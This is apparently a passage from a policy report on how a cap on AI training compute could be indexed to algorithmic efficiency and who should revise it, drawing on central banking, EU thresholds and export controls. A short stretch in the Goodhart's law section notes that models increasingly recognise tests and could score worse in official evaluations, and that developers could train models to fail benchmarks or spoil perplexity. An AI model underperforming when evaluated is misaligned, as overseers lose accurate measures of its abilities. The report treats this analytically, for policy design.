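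In the comments, one reader proposed a basket of leading benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) whose average score could rise by only a set percentage each year. A reply suggested measuring algorithmic improvement "in the same way economists measure inflation", with a basket that changes as people use AI for new things. The basket would only adjust the limit, which would still apply to training compute. However, the first reader later noticed that developers would have a reason to move into areas the basket did not cover. A possible remedy was to limit specialised models in a new area to the level general language models could already reach there.

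### Benchmark indices

Something like this basket now exists. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places models and tests on one scale. If Q is a model's capability, D the difficulty of a test and α a number that reflects how widely the difficulty of its questions varies, the model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. With α = 2, a model one unit better scores 88%, and a model two units better scores 98% (own calculation). Very good models therefore get nearly the same score, and the test can no longer rank them. Most tests reach this point within months or a few years. The method gets around this by linking tests through models that have been scored on several of them, much as price statisticians link an old basket to a new one.

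Tying the cap to an index assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities. This works fairly well on average, but Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test, and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on one that involves images. An average could be misleading for a cap meant to prevent dangerous abilities, because a model might be much better at breaking into computers than its overall score suggests, and an index that weighted every subject equally would hardly reflect that. Officials could give dangerous abilities more weight, but they would have to say in advance which abilities are dangerous (own suggestion).

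The index's current scores are also provisional. Its authors think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them so far. As more results come in, these difficulty estimates will change, and so will the capability scores that depend on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

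Even with a perfect capability score, officials could not work out the efficiency figure that the formula needs unless they also knew how much of a higher score came from additional computation. The two Llama families in the previous section imply that efficiency grows 4-fold and 20-fold a year. Starting from 10^24, the cap after one year would be 2.5 × 10^23 at the first rate and 5 × 10^22 at the second (own calculation).

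### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different measure, perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). His paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large amount of data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has not seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss. A lower value of either means the model predicts the text better.

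Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data falls to about 0.68–0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI staff soon added that this was not yet a specific proposal.

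Pachocki would limit perplexity itself, but it could also serve as an index for a compute cap (own suggestion). Officials would choose a level of perplexity and record each year the fewest FLOP anyone had used to reach it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated efficiency in much the same way. Unlike a test with a top mark, perplexity can still be used to distinguish between models as they improve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

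Loss per token isn't directly comparable between developers. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and smaller tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a whole passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.76 (own calculation). Officials can correct for this by dividing total loss by the number of characters. They would also need a common test text, since each company now uses its own.

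OpenAI's figures show how awkward perplexity could be as an index. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being nearly three years apart. Anyone judging progress by perplexity alone would have seen little in those years and then a sudden acceleration.

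The burst may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI tested perplexity on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that recent models train more on code than older ones did. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared code, web pages and other text on 19 models that anyone can download, and found that the choice of text made little difference to its results. That makes an artefact somewhat less likely, but it does not settle what happened with OpenAI's models.

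### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic published its loss figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. His evidence was how OpenAI's models scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch capability index. Faisal gives the figures.

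| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points. Epoch AI finds that leading models gain 16.6 points a year, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress, assuming the two scales match (own calculation). A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

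Kaplan also argues that developers could respond by changing how they train so that the loss looks worse, at almost no cost and without making the model weaker, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

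Ivanov's results suggest that a perplexity index would miss about half of the progress in capability (52%, with a 95% interval from 35 to 75%). Among his 19 models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3. If an index missed half of efficiency growth on a logarithmic scale, it would show 3.2-fold growth a year when actual growth was tenfold, and the cap would be 32 times too loose after three years (own calculation). The missed share could rise under a limit, as Ivanov acknowledges, because developers would then concentrate on whatever the limit did not restrict.

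This last problem is smaller for a compute cap than for a limit on perplexity. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning towards the cap, so developers could not add more of it without limit. They could still make it more efficient, and an index based on perplexity would not reflect the gain. An index for a compute cap should therefore measure models after all their training. Kaplan also wants a capability score for finished models, along with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

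### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Under Britain's corset, for example, banks kept lending outside the figures the authorities were watching.

Tying the cap to an efficiency index would reverse developers' incentives. Today they want high scores, which attract customers and investors, and some tune their models to do well on tests. This makes efficiency growth look faster than it is and would push an indexed cap too low. With an indexed cap, leading developers would all gain if progress looked slow. The table shows how they might make it look slow (own analysis, except where the text below names a source).

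| Figure in the index | How to make efficiency look lower | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Add useless computation to a run | Use only the most economical model at each level |
| Benchmark scores | Withhold the best model, or train it to fail | Secret tests and auditors inside the companies |
| Perplexity | Train the model to predict some text badly | Test the finished model on useful tasks as well |
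| New methods | Keep them secret | Duty to disclose them to inspectors |

Perplexity is the easiest of these to spoil on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it can be as capable as any other model. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, but agreed that a developer could trivially sabotage a model's perplexity on a given set of texts.

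Developers would find it harder to lower benchmark scores deliberately without losing business, because customers will leave if a model does badly on useful tasks, and officials can test whatever is on sale. Officials have less access to models that companies keep for their own use, a gap that Kaplan's proposal for outside auditors inside the laboratories addresses. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Pachocki expects this to continue. A model could then do worse in an official test than in ordinary use, even if its developer did not intend it.

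Competition would provide some protection against companies hiding their progress. A company that publishes an impressive result gets all of the publicity, while the lower cap that follows affects every company. With many developers, each would have little reason to hide its progress for the common benefit, but three or four leading companies could more easily hold back results together (own argument).

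Officials could also collect their own data instead of relying on developers' figures. Just as price statisticians send people into shops, a public laboratory could train small models each year with the best methods it knew and record how much computation they needed for a fixed set of tasks (own suggestion). Patel and Han's experiments already come close to this. The laboratory would miss secret methods and gains that appear only in larger runs. It would also have to keep its results confidential, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban this kind of research.

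Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss a similar problem for a limit on the share of computing power that companies use to improve AI. Their definition has to work even when companies relabel their activities to escape it, so in doubtful cases they prefer to count too much rather than too little. A cap formula could be similarly cautious by setting a minimum reduction, for instance to a third each year, and allowing the index to make the reduction larger but not smaller. US pensions have a comparable safeguard in the other direction, since they do not fall when prices do.

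A one-sided rule exaggerates random errors, however. Suppose efficiency triples every year, but the index shows it rising 1.5-fold in one year and sixfold in the next. A plain formula would still correctly cut the cap ninefold over the two years, because the errors cancel out. The one-sided rule would cut it threefold and then sixfold, for a total of 18-fold, twice the correct amount (own calculation). Recalculating from the base year would limit the damage, but only if the rule then allowed the cap to rise.

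Maintaining the index also takes judgment. Price statisticians decide when a new product enters the basket and how much of a higher price reflects better quality, and the Boskin Commission's estimate shows how much such choices can matter. Officials running an AI index would have to replace its tests far more often, decide which results to trust, and judge whether a sudden jump was real. Each choice could change the cap by a factor of two or more. A formula would therefore move much of the discretion from the people who set the cap to the people who measure efficiency, and developers and governments would have the same reasons to pressure the people measuring.

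## Would an independent expert body keep the cap tight?

If a formula leaves so much to the people who measure efficiency, the parties might as well let carefully chosen experts set the cap openly. Economists call this delegation. Its usual form in monetary policy is central bank independence, in which the law protects the bank from government instructions and its officials from dismissal over policy.

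### Appointing someone stricter than the public

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of monetary policy to somebody who dislikes inflation more than the public does. That person has less reason to create surprise inflation. Workers and firms know this, so they build less inflation into their contracts.

The disadvantage appears when the economy suffers a shock, such as a jump in oil prices. A central bank can soften the fall in output by accepting extra inflation for a while, but a strict banker will do less of this than the public would like.

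A small model shows the trade-off. Let y be output, as a percentage above or below normal:

y = (π − πe) + shock

The shock is +3 or −3 with equal probability. The bank sees it before acting, but people sign their contracts earlier. The public wants output 2% above normal, and its loss is π² + (y − 2)². The banker minimises π² + w(y − 2)², where w is the weight on output. A banker who shares the public's views has w = 1, and one who cares only about inflation has w = 0 (own calculation).

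| Banker | Average inflation | Inflation after a bad shock | Output after a bad shock | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the public's views (w = 1) | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 12.5 |
| Cares half as much about output (w = 0.5) | 1 | 2 | −2 | 10 |
| Cares only about inflation (w = 0) | 0 | 0 | −3 | 13 |
| Shares the public's views, but pays a penalty for inflation | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 8.5 |

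The moderately strict banker does better than either extreme. Rogoff proved more generally that the best choice is someone stricter than the public who still gives output some weight.

The last row shows Carl Walsh's solution from *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995). Walsh kept the ordinary banker and added a contract that penalizes the banker by a fixed amount for every point of inflation. In this example, a penalty of 4 units of loss per point cancels the average temptation to inflate and leaves the response to shocks unchanged, so society no longer has to give up flexibility.

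New Zealand had adopted something similar in 1989. Its finance minister and central bank governor signed a public agreement on an inflation target, at first 0 to 2%, and the government could dismiss a governor who missed it. Inflation went above 2% in the mid-1990s. The governor kept his job, and in December 1996 a new government widened the target to 0 to 3%.

### A strict official in charge of the cap

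The same reasoning applies to the earlier invented investment example, in which relaxing the cap did $300 billion of harm a year. Suppose the parties appoint an official who counts that harm double, at $600 billion. This official would hold the cap even if investors had built so much that holding it cost $500 billion. Investors can foresee this, so they build less, and the yearly loss is $100 billion instead of $300 billion.

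Now suppose research shows that the true harm is only $60 billion a year. The public would want to relax the cap, because leaving capacity idle costs $100 billion a year. The official still counts the harm double, as $120 billion, and keeps the cap, which wastes $40 billion a year (own calculation).

Choosing the official would also be harder than choosing a central banker. Candidates to run a central bank mostly disagree over a percentage point or two of inflation. AI researchers disagree about whether training beyond a cap would be a modest risk or could end in catastrophe, so the choice of official would largely settle the policy (own argument). A government that wanted a loose cap could get one without changing the law, by appointing someone who considers the risk modest.

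A contract like Walsh's would be hard to write for a compute cap, because effective compute has no published measure comparable to the inflation rate that could be used to judge officials. The parties could instead penalise officials for each scheduled reduction they skipped, but officials would then make reductions even when they had good evidence that efficiency gains had slowed (own argument).

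### Who enforces the contract?

McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* objects that such contracts only move the problem to the government, which has to enforce the penalty and faces the same temptation to inflate. The government can therefore waive the penalty or rewrite the agreement, as New Zealand's did when it widened the target. Henrik Jensen's *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (1997) shows formally that delegation helps only to the extent that taking the power back would harm the government.

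Defenders of delegation answer that governments do find revoking it difficult, because they have to change a law in public, under scrutiny from the opposition and financial markets. A slow repeal also gives people time to adjust their wage contracts, as would the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested.

This defence is weaker for a compute cap (own argument). Data centres last much longer than wage contracts, so even if a government needed two years to dismiss the experts and loosen the cap, most of the buildings would still be standing. In the invented example, if investors had bet on a looser cap, the government would gain $200 billion a year by overruling a strict official. Delegation would keep the cap tight only if overruling the official did the government more harm, politically or otherwise, than that gain was worth.

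### Did independence lower inflation?

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's independence from 1 to 4, mostly on legal features such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank must finance government deficits. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and had average inflation of about 3%. New Zealand, before its reform, scored 1 and had 7.6%, and Spain scored 1.5 and had 8.5%. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so countries seemed able to keep inflation low without losing output or jobs.

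But 16 countries is a small sample, and a third factor could explain the pattern. Adam Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation, and that where they have political influence they secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. He built an index of that influence from features such as federalism and the way a country regulates its banks. Once he controlled for this index, independence no longer helped explain inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, looked at about 60 countries since 1973 and found that openness to trade, political stability and public debt mattered much more than the central bank's legal independence.

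Posen also found that independent central banks lost no less output than others when they reduced inflation. They should have lost less if independence had made their promises more believable. Volcker's experience was similar. Investors might likewise wait to see a cap authority refuse a few requests before they believed it would keep the cap tight.

Dozens of countries changed their central bank laws in the 1990s, which let economists compare inflation before and after. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation, most strongly in democracies. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that reform helped most in countries with moderately strong checks on government. Countries with strong checks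 needed it less, and governments with weak checks ignored the new law. These studies do not fully answer Posen, because reforming governments may have already turned against inflation before changing the law.

A central bank can also be independent in law but not in practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks* (Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, 1992) found no relation between inflation and legal independence in developing countries, but it did find one between inflation and how often the governor changed. Argentina changed its governor almost once a year between 1950 and 1989.

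### What political pressure does

*Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel 2024) counts personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, using archives such as the presidents' daily diaries. Richard Nixon had about 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. Historians know that Nixon pressed Burns to loosen policy before the 1972 election. Because not every meeting involves pressure, Drechsel used that period as a reference and looked for similar patterns in other years.

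He estimates that six months of pressure at half the level Nixon applied raises prices by some 7 to 8% over the following decade, with little or no gain in output. The estimate depends heavily on one president and one chairman, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder searched country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and found that politicians who applied pressure nearly always wanted looser monetary policy.

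Turkey went much further. Its central bank had been legally independent since 2001, but President Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The third, Naci Ağbal, lost his job two days after raising the main interest rate to 19%. His successor began cutting in September 2021 and had lowered it to 8.5% by February 2023. Official inflation rose from about 20% to a peak of 85.5% in October 2022. Energy prices pushed inflation up everywhere that year, but in the euro area it peaked at 10.6%.

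Refet Gürkaynak and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Exchange Rate and Inflation under Weak Monetary Policy* that Turkey's economy behaved much as textbooks predict when a central bank responds too weakly to inflation. After the 2023 election a new team raised the interest rate to 50%, but inflation was still above 30% at the end of 2025. Turkey is evidence that dismissing central bankers can quickly undo a central bank's legal independence, but it is poor evidence for time inconsistency, because Erdoğan acted on a mistaken belief and did not share the public's aims, as the model assumes a policymaker does.

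A government that pressured a cap authority would get a less clear warning than Turkey's government did. Turks could see prices rise within months, but a cap ten times too loose might have no visible effect until someone trained a dangerous model (own argument).

### The Federal Reserve in court

In August 2025 President Trump, who had long demanded lower interest rates, announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. He cited allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. By law, a president may remove a governor only "for cause". No president had removed a Fed official since the bank's creation in 1913 (Reuters, *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). Cook says the case is really about her refusal to give in to political pressure over interest rates (Sherman, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for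 now*, 2026).

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court let Cook stay on the Fed Board while her case continues, by a vote of 5–4 according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Powers, Shields Federal Governor Cook* (2026). The ruling is narrow. ABC News' *Supreme Court blocks Trump, for now, from firing Fed Board member* (2026) reports that the court said Trump had not given Cook the protections she was entitled to. A later attempt to fire her might therefore succeed if it followed the proper procedure.

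A second ruling that day matters more for a compute cap. The court upheld Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission and overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had protected members of such agencies from dismissal. Sherman reports that presidents may now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, except those of the Federal Reserve. In a May 2025 order, the court had distinguished the Fed from other agencies as a "quasi-private" body in the tradition of the first national banks.

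A new American AI agency would have no such tradition. Congress could write fixed terms and protection from dismissal into its founding law, but under the Slaughter ruling a president could probably ignore them (own inference). Rogoff's solution would then fail in the United States, because a president who disliked a strict official could replace that official the same day.

### Three ways to update a threshold

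The European Union has considered how to revise its 10^25 FLOP threshold, which triggers extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, and their views are not the Commission's.

An automatic threshold could follow the largest AI models, for example by staying a factor of ten below the largest known training run. Nobody would have to meet to adjust it, but developers could not plan around it, and it might not account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that such a threshold would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, while a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028.

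Reviews at fixed dates would give officials time to consult and gather evidence, but companies could time their projects and announcements around them, and the field might change too much between reviews. A permanent expert body making continuous assessments could act whenever the evidence changed and would build up its own expertise, but it would need a large staff, and companies would face more uncertainty.

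Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment and suggest a review twice a year. They also propose publishing likely future ranges for the threshold, without committing to them. Central banks similarly publish forecasts of their own interest rates (own comparison).

All three methods are vulnerable to what Erben and colleagues call strategic disclosure, in which companies choose what to reveal, and when, to influence the threshold. A company could announce a huge training run to push up an automatic threshold. It could also show a continuous assessor a new ability it had no plans to sell, if the resulting change in the threshold would hurt its rivals. Experts who depend on companies for information are therefore less independent than their legal status suggests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the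 AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and call for a way to check the companies' compute figures.

Erben and colleagues expect the threshold mostly to rise, because they want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the computation used for such models has grown four- or fivefold a year. They accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but they would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many older models. They recommend raising it immediately to 10^26.

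Part of their reasoning is about workload. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Kumar and Manning's middle forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is right, those 36 staff would have between four and five models each (own calculation). For a reporting duty, it makes sense to match the threshold to the number of staff. A body in charge of a cap would face the same pressure, because each reduction would give it smaller clusters to oversee as well. If its budget did not grow, it would have a respectable reason to stop lowering the cap, even if none of its members sympathised with the industry (own argument).

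### Has the EU changed its figure?

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the law gives it. However, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the law contains no formula for the adjustment. The law also sets no date for it.

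Bertuzzi reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief governments that September on an update to the threshold. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In September 2026, Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25.

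A revision had the support of the law, several governments and prominent experts, but more than a year of discussion produced no new threshold. The delay may have been deliberate. A higher threshold would release some companies from their duties just as enforcement began, and Bertuzzi describes a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. The Commission is also a political body. The Act gives it a scientific panel, which can only alert it to particular models and cannot change the threshold.

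If efficiency tripled every year, a cap authority as slow as the Commission, whose delay ran 14 months from July 2025 to September 2026, would leave the cap 3.6 times too loose (own calculation).

### The limits on supercomputer exports

The United States has much longer experience of revising a computing limit. During and after the Cold War, it required a licence to export powerful computers to countries that might use them to design weapons. It measured the computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

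From 1996 the rules divided countries into tiers. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in the tier that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The limit for military buyers was lower until the government merged the two limits in 2000. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the civilian limit five times in under three years. The last column shows what the limit would have been if it had doubled every 18 months from 1995, a rough measure of progress in ordinary computers (own calculation).

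| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | 7,000 doubled every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 40,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 52,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 65,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 79,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 126,000 |

Much of this looks like justified updating. By 1999 the old limits had begun to affect desktop computers, and Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer that the government would not let it export freely. Requiring a licence for machines anybody could buy in a shop did little for security. Until 2000 the limit lagged well behind the hardware. The increase of January 2001 roughly caught up with the hardware, and the increase a year later went about 50% beyond it.

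The comparison assumes that 7,000 was the right figure to begin with. A 1998 report by the US Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), gave reason to doubt that. The report, *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls*, found that officials had relied heavily on a study they had commissioned from Stanford University and had not analysed how countries of concern might use the faster machines for military purposes.

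The GAO raised the issue again in 2002, in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls*. Congress had required the president to report on the military uses of computers and their effect on national security before each increase in the threshold. The report on the increase to 190,000 MTOPS concentrated on how widely available such computers would soon be, and the GAO judged that it did not adequately address the subjects Congress had specified.

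This suggests a test for telling justified updating from drift (own suggestion). An update is justified if the reviewers ask what level now serves the limit's purpose, and it is drift if they start from the last figure and ask only how far the market has moved. The American reviewers did some of both. They had good evidence that the old limits were obsolete, but they hardly examined what the new ones would allow.

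The limits had also become easier to evade. In December 2000 the GAO called the system ineffective because a buyer could link many small, unrestricted computers into one powerful machine. Exporters could cite this as a reason to drop the limits. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006. If people could evade a compute cap the same way, that would be a reason to monitor smaller clusters. But a review body that heard mainly from the industry might conclude that the cap was not worth keeping.

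In 1997 Congress tried to slow the process by requiring the president to notify it 180 days before an increase for these countries took effect. The computer industry complained that its products were out of date by the end of the wait, and in 2000 Congress cut it to 60 days. No company had a comparable interest in keeping the limit low, and the officials who worried about weapons had to make their case again at every review.

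The export limits are more like a compute cap than central banking is, in that a few large companies gain from a looser limit while everyone bears the risk. But they were set by the president rather than an independent body, on advice from departments including Commerce, which also promotes exports. The record therefore shows what review can do without independence, but not whether independent officials would have been stricter.

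### Why there is no carbon central bank

In *Credible Carbon Policy* (2003), Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash applied Kydland and Prescott's argument to climate change. Once companies have built clean power stations, a government is tempted to lower the carbon price that made them worth building. The three economists proposed that governments hand decisions about the carbon price to an independent agency, as many had done with interest rates.

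Several versions followed, including a Carbon Market Efficiency Board modelled on the Federal Reserve, which a group of US senators proposed in 2007. If permits became too expensive, the board could let companies borrow more of them from future years. Its powers were mainly for giving relief, so it was not much like the strict official Rogoff had in mind. The Lieberman–Warner climate bill included the board, but the bill failed in the Senate in June 2008.

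The price of carbon permits in Europe fell below €5 in 2013. In *Governance of CO2 Markets* (2014), Christian de Perthuis and Raphaël Trotignon called for an independent authority that could change the supply of permits. Wilfried Rickels and colleagues, in *Procure, Bank, Release* (2022), suggested a carbon central bank that would buy certificates for carbon removed from the air and release them when permits became scarce.

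The EU chose a formula instead of an expert body. Since 2019, its Market Stability Reserve has taken emissions permits off the market when the surplus exceeds 833 million and released some when it falls below 400 million, so nobody has to judge what the right price is. But legislators kept control of the formula and the cap's rate of decline, and have since changed them more than once.

EU law was one obstacle to an independent authority. Under a doctrine from a 1958 court case, *Meroni*, the EU's institutions may not give an agency wide discretion over policy. The European Central Bank avoids this problem because it is established by the EU treaties, and member states can change the treaties only unanimously. Legislators could create a carbon authority through ordinary legislation, but they could also abolish it that way, so McCallum's objection applies here too.

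Politicians also had less reason to give up control of carbon caps than of monetary policy. The countries that made their central banks independent in the 1990s had mostly been through high inflation, and Alesina and Summers had reported that independence did not reduce growth. A tighter carbon cap has obvious costs, and they fall on particular industries and regions. *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy* (2016), by William Acworth, Godefroy Grosjean and colleagues, treats delegating the cap as a question of legitimacy as well as economics, because voters may reasonably expect elected politicians to decide who pays. In 2008 Britain settled for an expert Climate Change Committee, which recommends limits on emissions, while Parliament sets them.

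The costs of a compute cap would be even more concentrated than those of carbon policy, falling on a few companies and the countries where they operate. Those companies would press governments to keep the final decision on the cap, and a government that expected to want a looser cap later would have its own reasons to agree (own argument).

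## How much freedom should the experts have?

A government that won't give experts full control of a compute cap can still let them choose within limits. Economists who study delegation now mostly ask where those limits should lie, instead of choosing between a fixed rule and full discretion. The answer depends on what the experts know that the rule-makers do not, and on how strongly the experts favour a looser policy.

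Experts have a claim to freedom only if they know something the public doesn't. The economist Patrick Kehoe argues in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion* that if the Federal Reserve has no such knowledge, society can simply tell it what to do. Reviewers of a compute cap might have a better claim than central bankers (own argument), because inspectors would show them training records and secret methods that they could not publish without helping others build stronger models.

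### A ceiling on inflation

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, added private knowledge to the kind of model that Barro and Gordon had used. Workers and firms agree on wages. The central bank then learns something about the economy that nobody else can see, and chooses inflation. In the simplest version, the loss is

L = ½[u² + (π − θ)²], where u = u* + πe − π

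As before, u is unemployment, u* its natural rate, π inflation and πe expected inflation. The new term, θ, is the inflation rate that would be best in current conditions if unemployment did not matter. It averages zero, and only the bank knows its value. The bank can therefore excuse high inflation by claiming that θ is high.

Athey and colleagues prove that, under a fairly common condition on how θ varies, a simple ceiling on inflation does best. The bank may choose any inflation rate up to the ceiling. The rule needs no floor, because the bank is never tempted to set inflation too low. A more complicated rule, such as punishing the bank next year for high inflation this year, would not improve on the ceiling, because the bank in this model shares the public's aims and any punishment hurts the public too.

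Suppose the natural rate is 3% and θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −8 and 8 (own calculation, with invented numbers).

| Arrangement | Average inflation (%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0 | 15.2 |
| Free choice | 3 | 14.3 |
| Free choice up to a ceiling of 2% | 1 | 12.0 |

In this model, a higher natural rate means a stronger temptation to inflate, so the best ceiling is lower. It falls from 3.2% when the natural rate is 1% to 0.7% when the natural rate is 6%. Once the natural rate reaches 8%, the bank should have no discretion and should keep inflation at zero.

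Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reached a similar result for a person who is tempted to overspend but may also face real emergencies. Under certain conditions, the best commitment is a minimum level of saving, with free choice above it. The minimum does no harm in the most extreme cases, because a tempted person with free choice would then spend more than even the worst emergency could justify. The person should have less freedom when the temptation is strong relative to how much real needs vary. Amador and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could support caps on government spending.

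Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original paper's results. They showed that the best arrangement can sometimes include wasteful penalties, so a plain limit is not always enough.

For compute, the equivalent is a published ceiling on each year's cap (this comparison is the report's own). Reviewers could set the cap as far below the ceiling as they liked, but not above it.

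The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Athey and colleagues assume that θ takes a new value each period, independent of earlier ones, whereas efficiency gains accumulate, so a surprise this year still matters next year. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) finds that when shocks to a government's budget last, the best rule depends on what happened before. *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model* (Fujiwara) likewise finds that the limits on inflation should depend on the past, and that the bank needs a floor as well as a ceiling.

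### When do reviewers beat a schedule?

A simple calculation shows how long a preset schedule stays more accurate than biased reviewers. All its inputs are illustrative, and errors are measured in orders of magnitude (own calculation).

Suppose forecasts of yearly efficiency growth are typically off by 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. By the drift formula, the schedule's typical error after t years is 0.3t. The reviewers prefer a cap that is 0.3 orders of magnitude too loose, and their measurements are typically off by another 0.4. With squared losses, their typical error is

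√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

which is a factor of about three. It stays the same every year because they measure efficiency afresh. The schedule becomes less accurate than the reviewers after 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7 years. The table shows how this break-even time changes with each input.

| Input | Break-even if halved (years) | Break-even if doubled (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about yearly growth (0.3) | 3.3 | 0.8 |
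| Reviewers' bias (0.3) | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Reviewers' measurement noise (0.4) | 1.2 | 2.8 |

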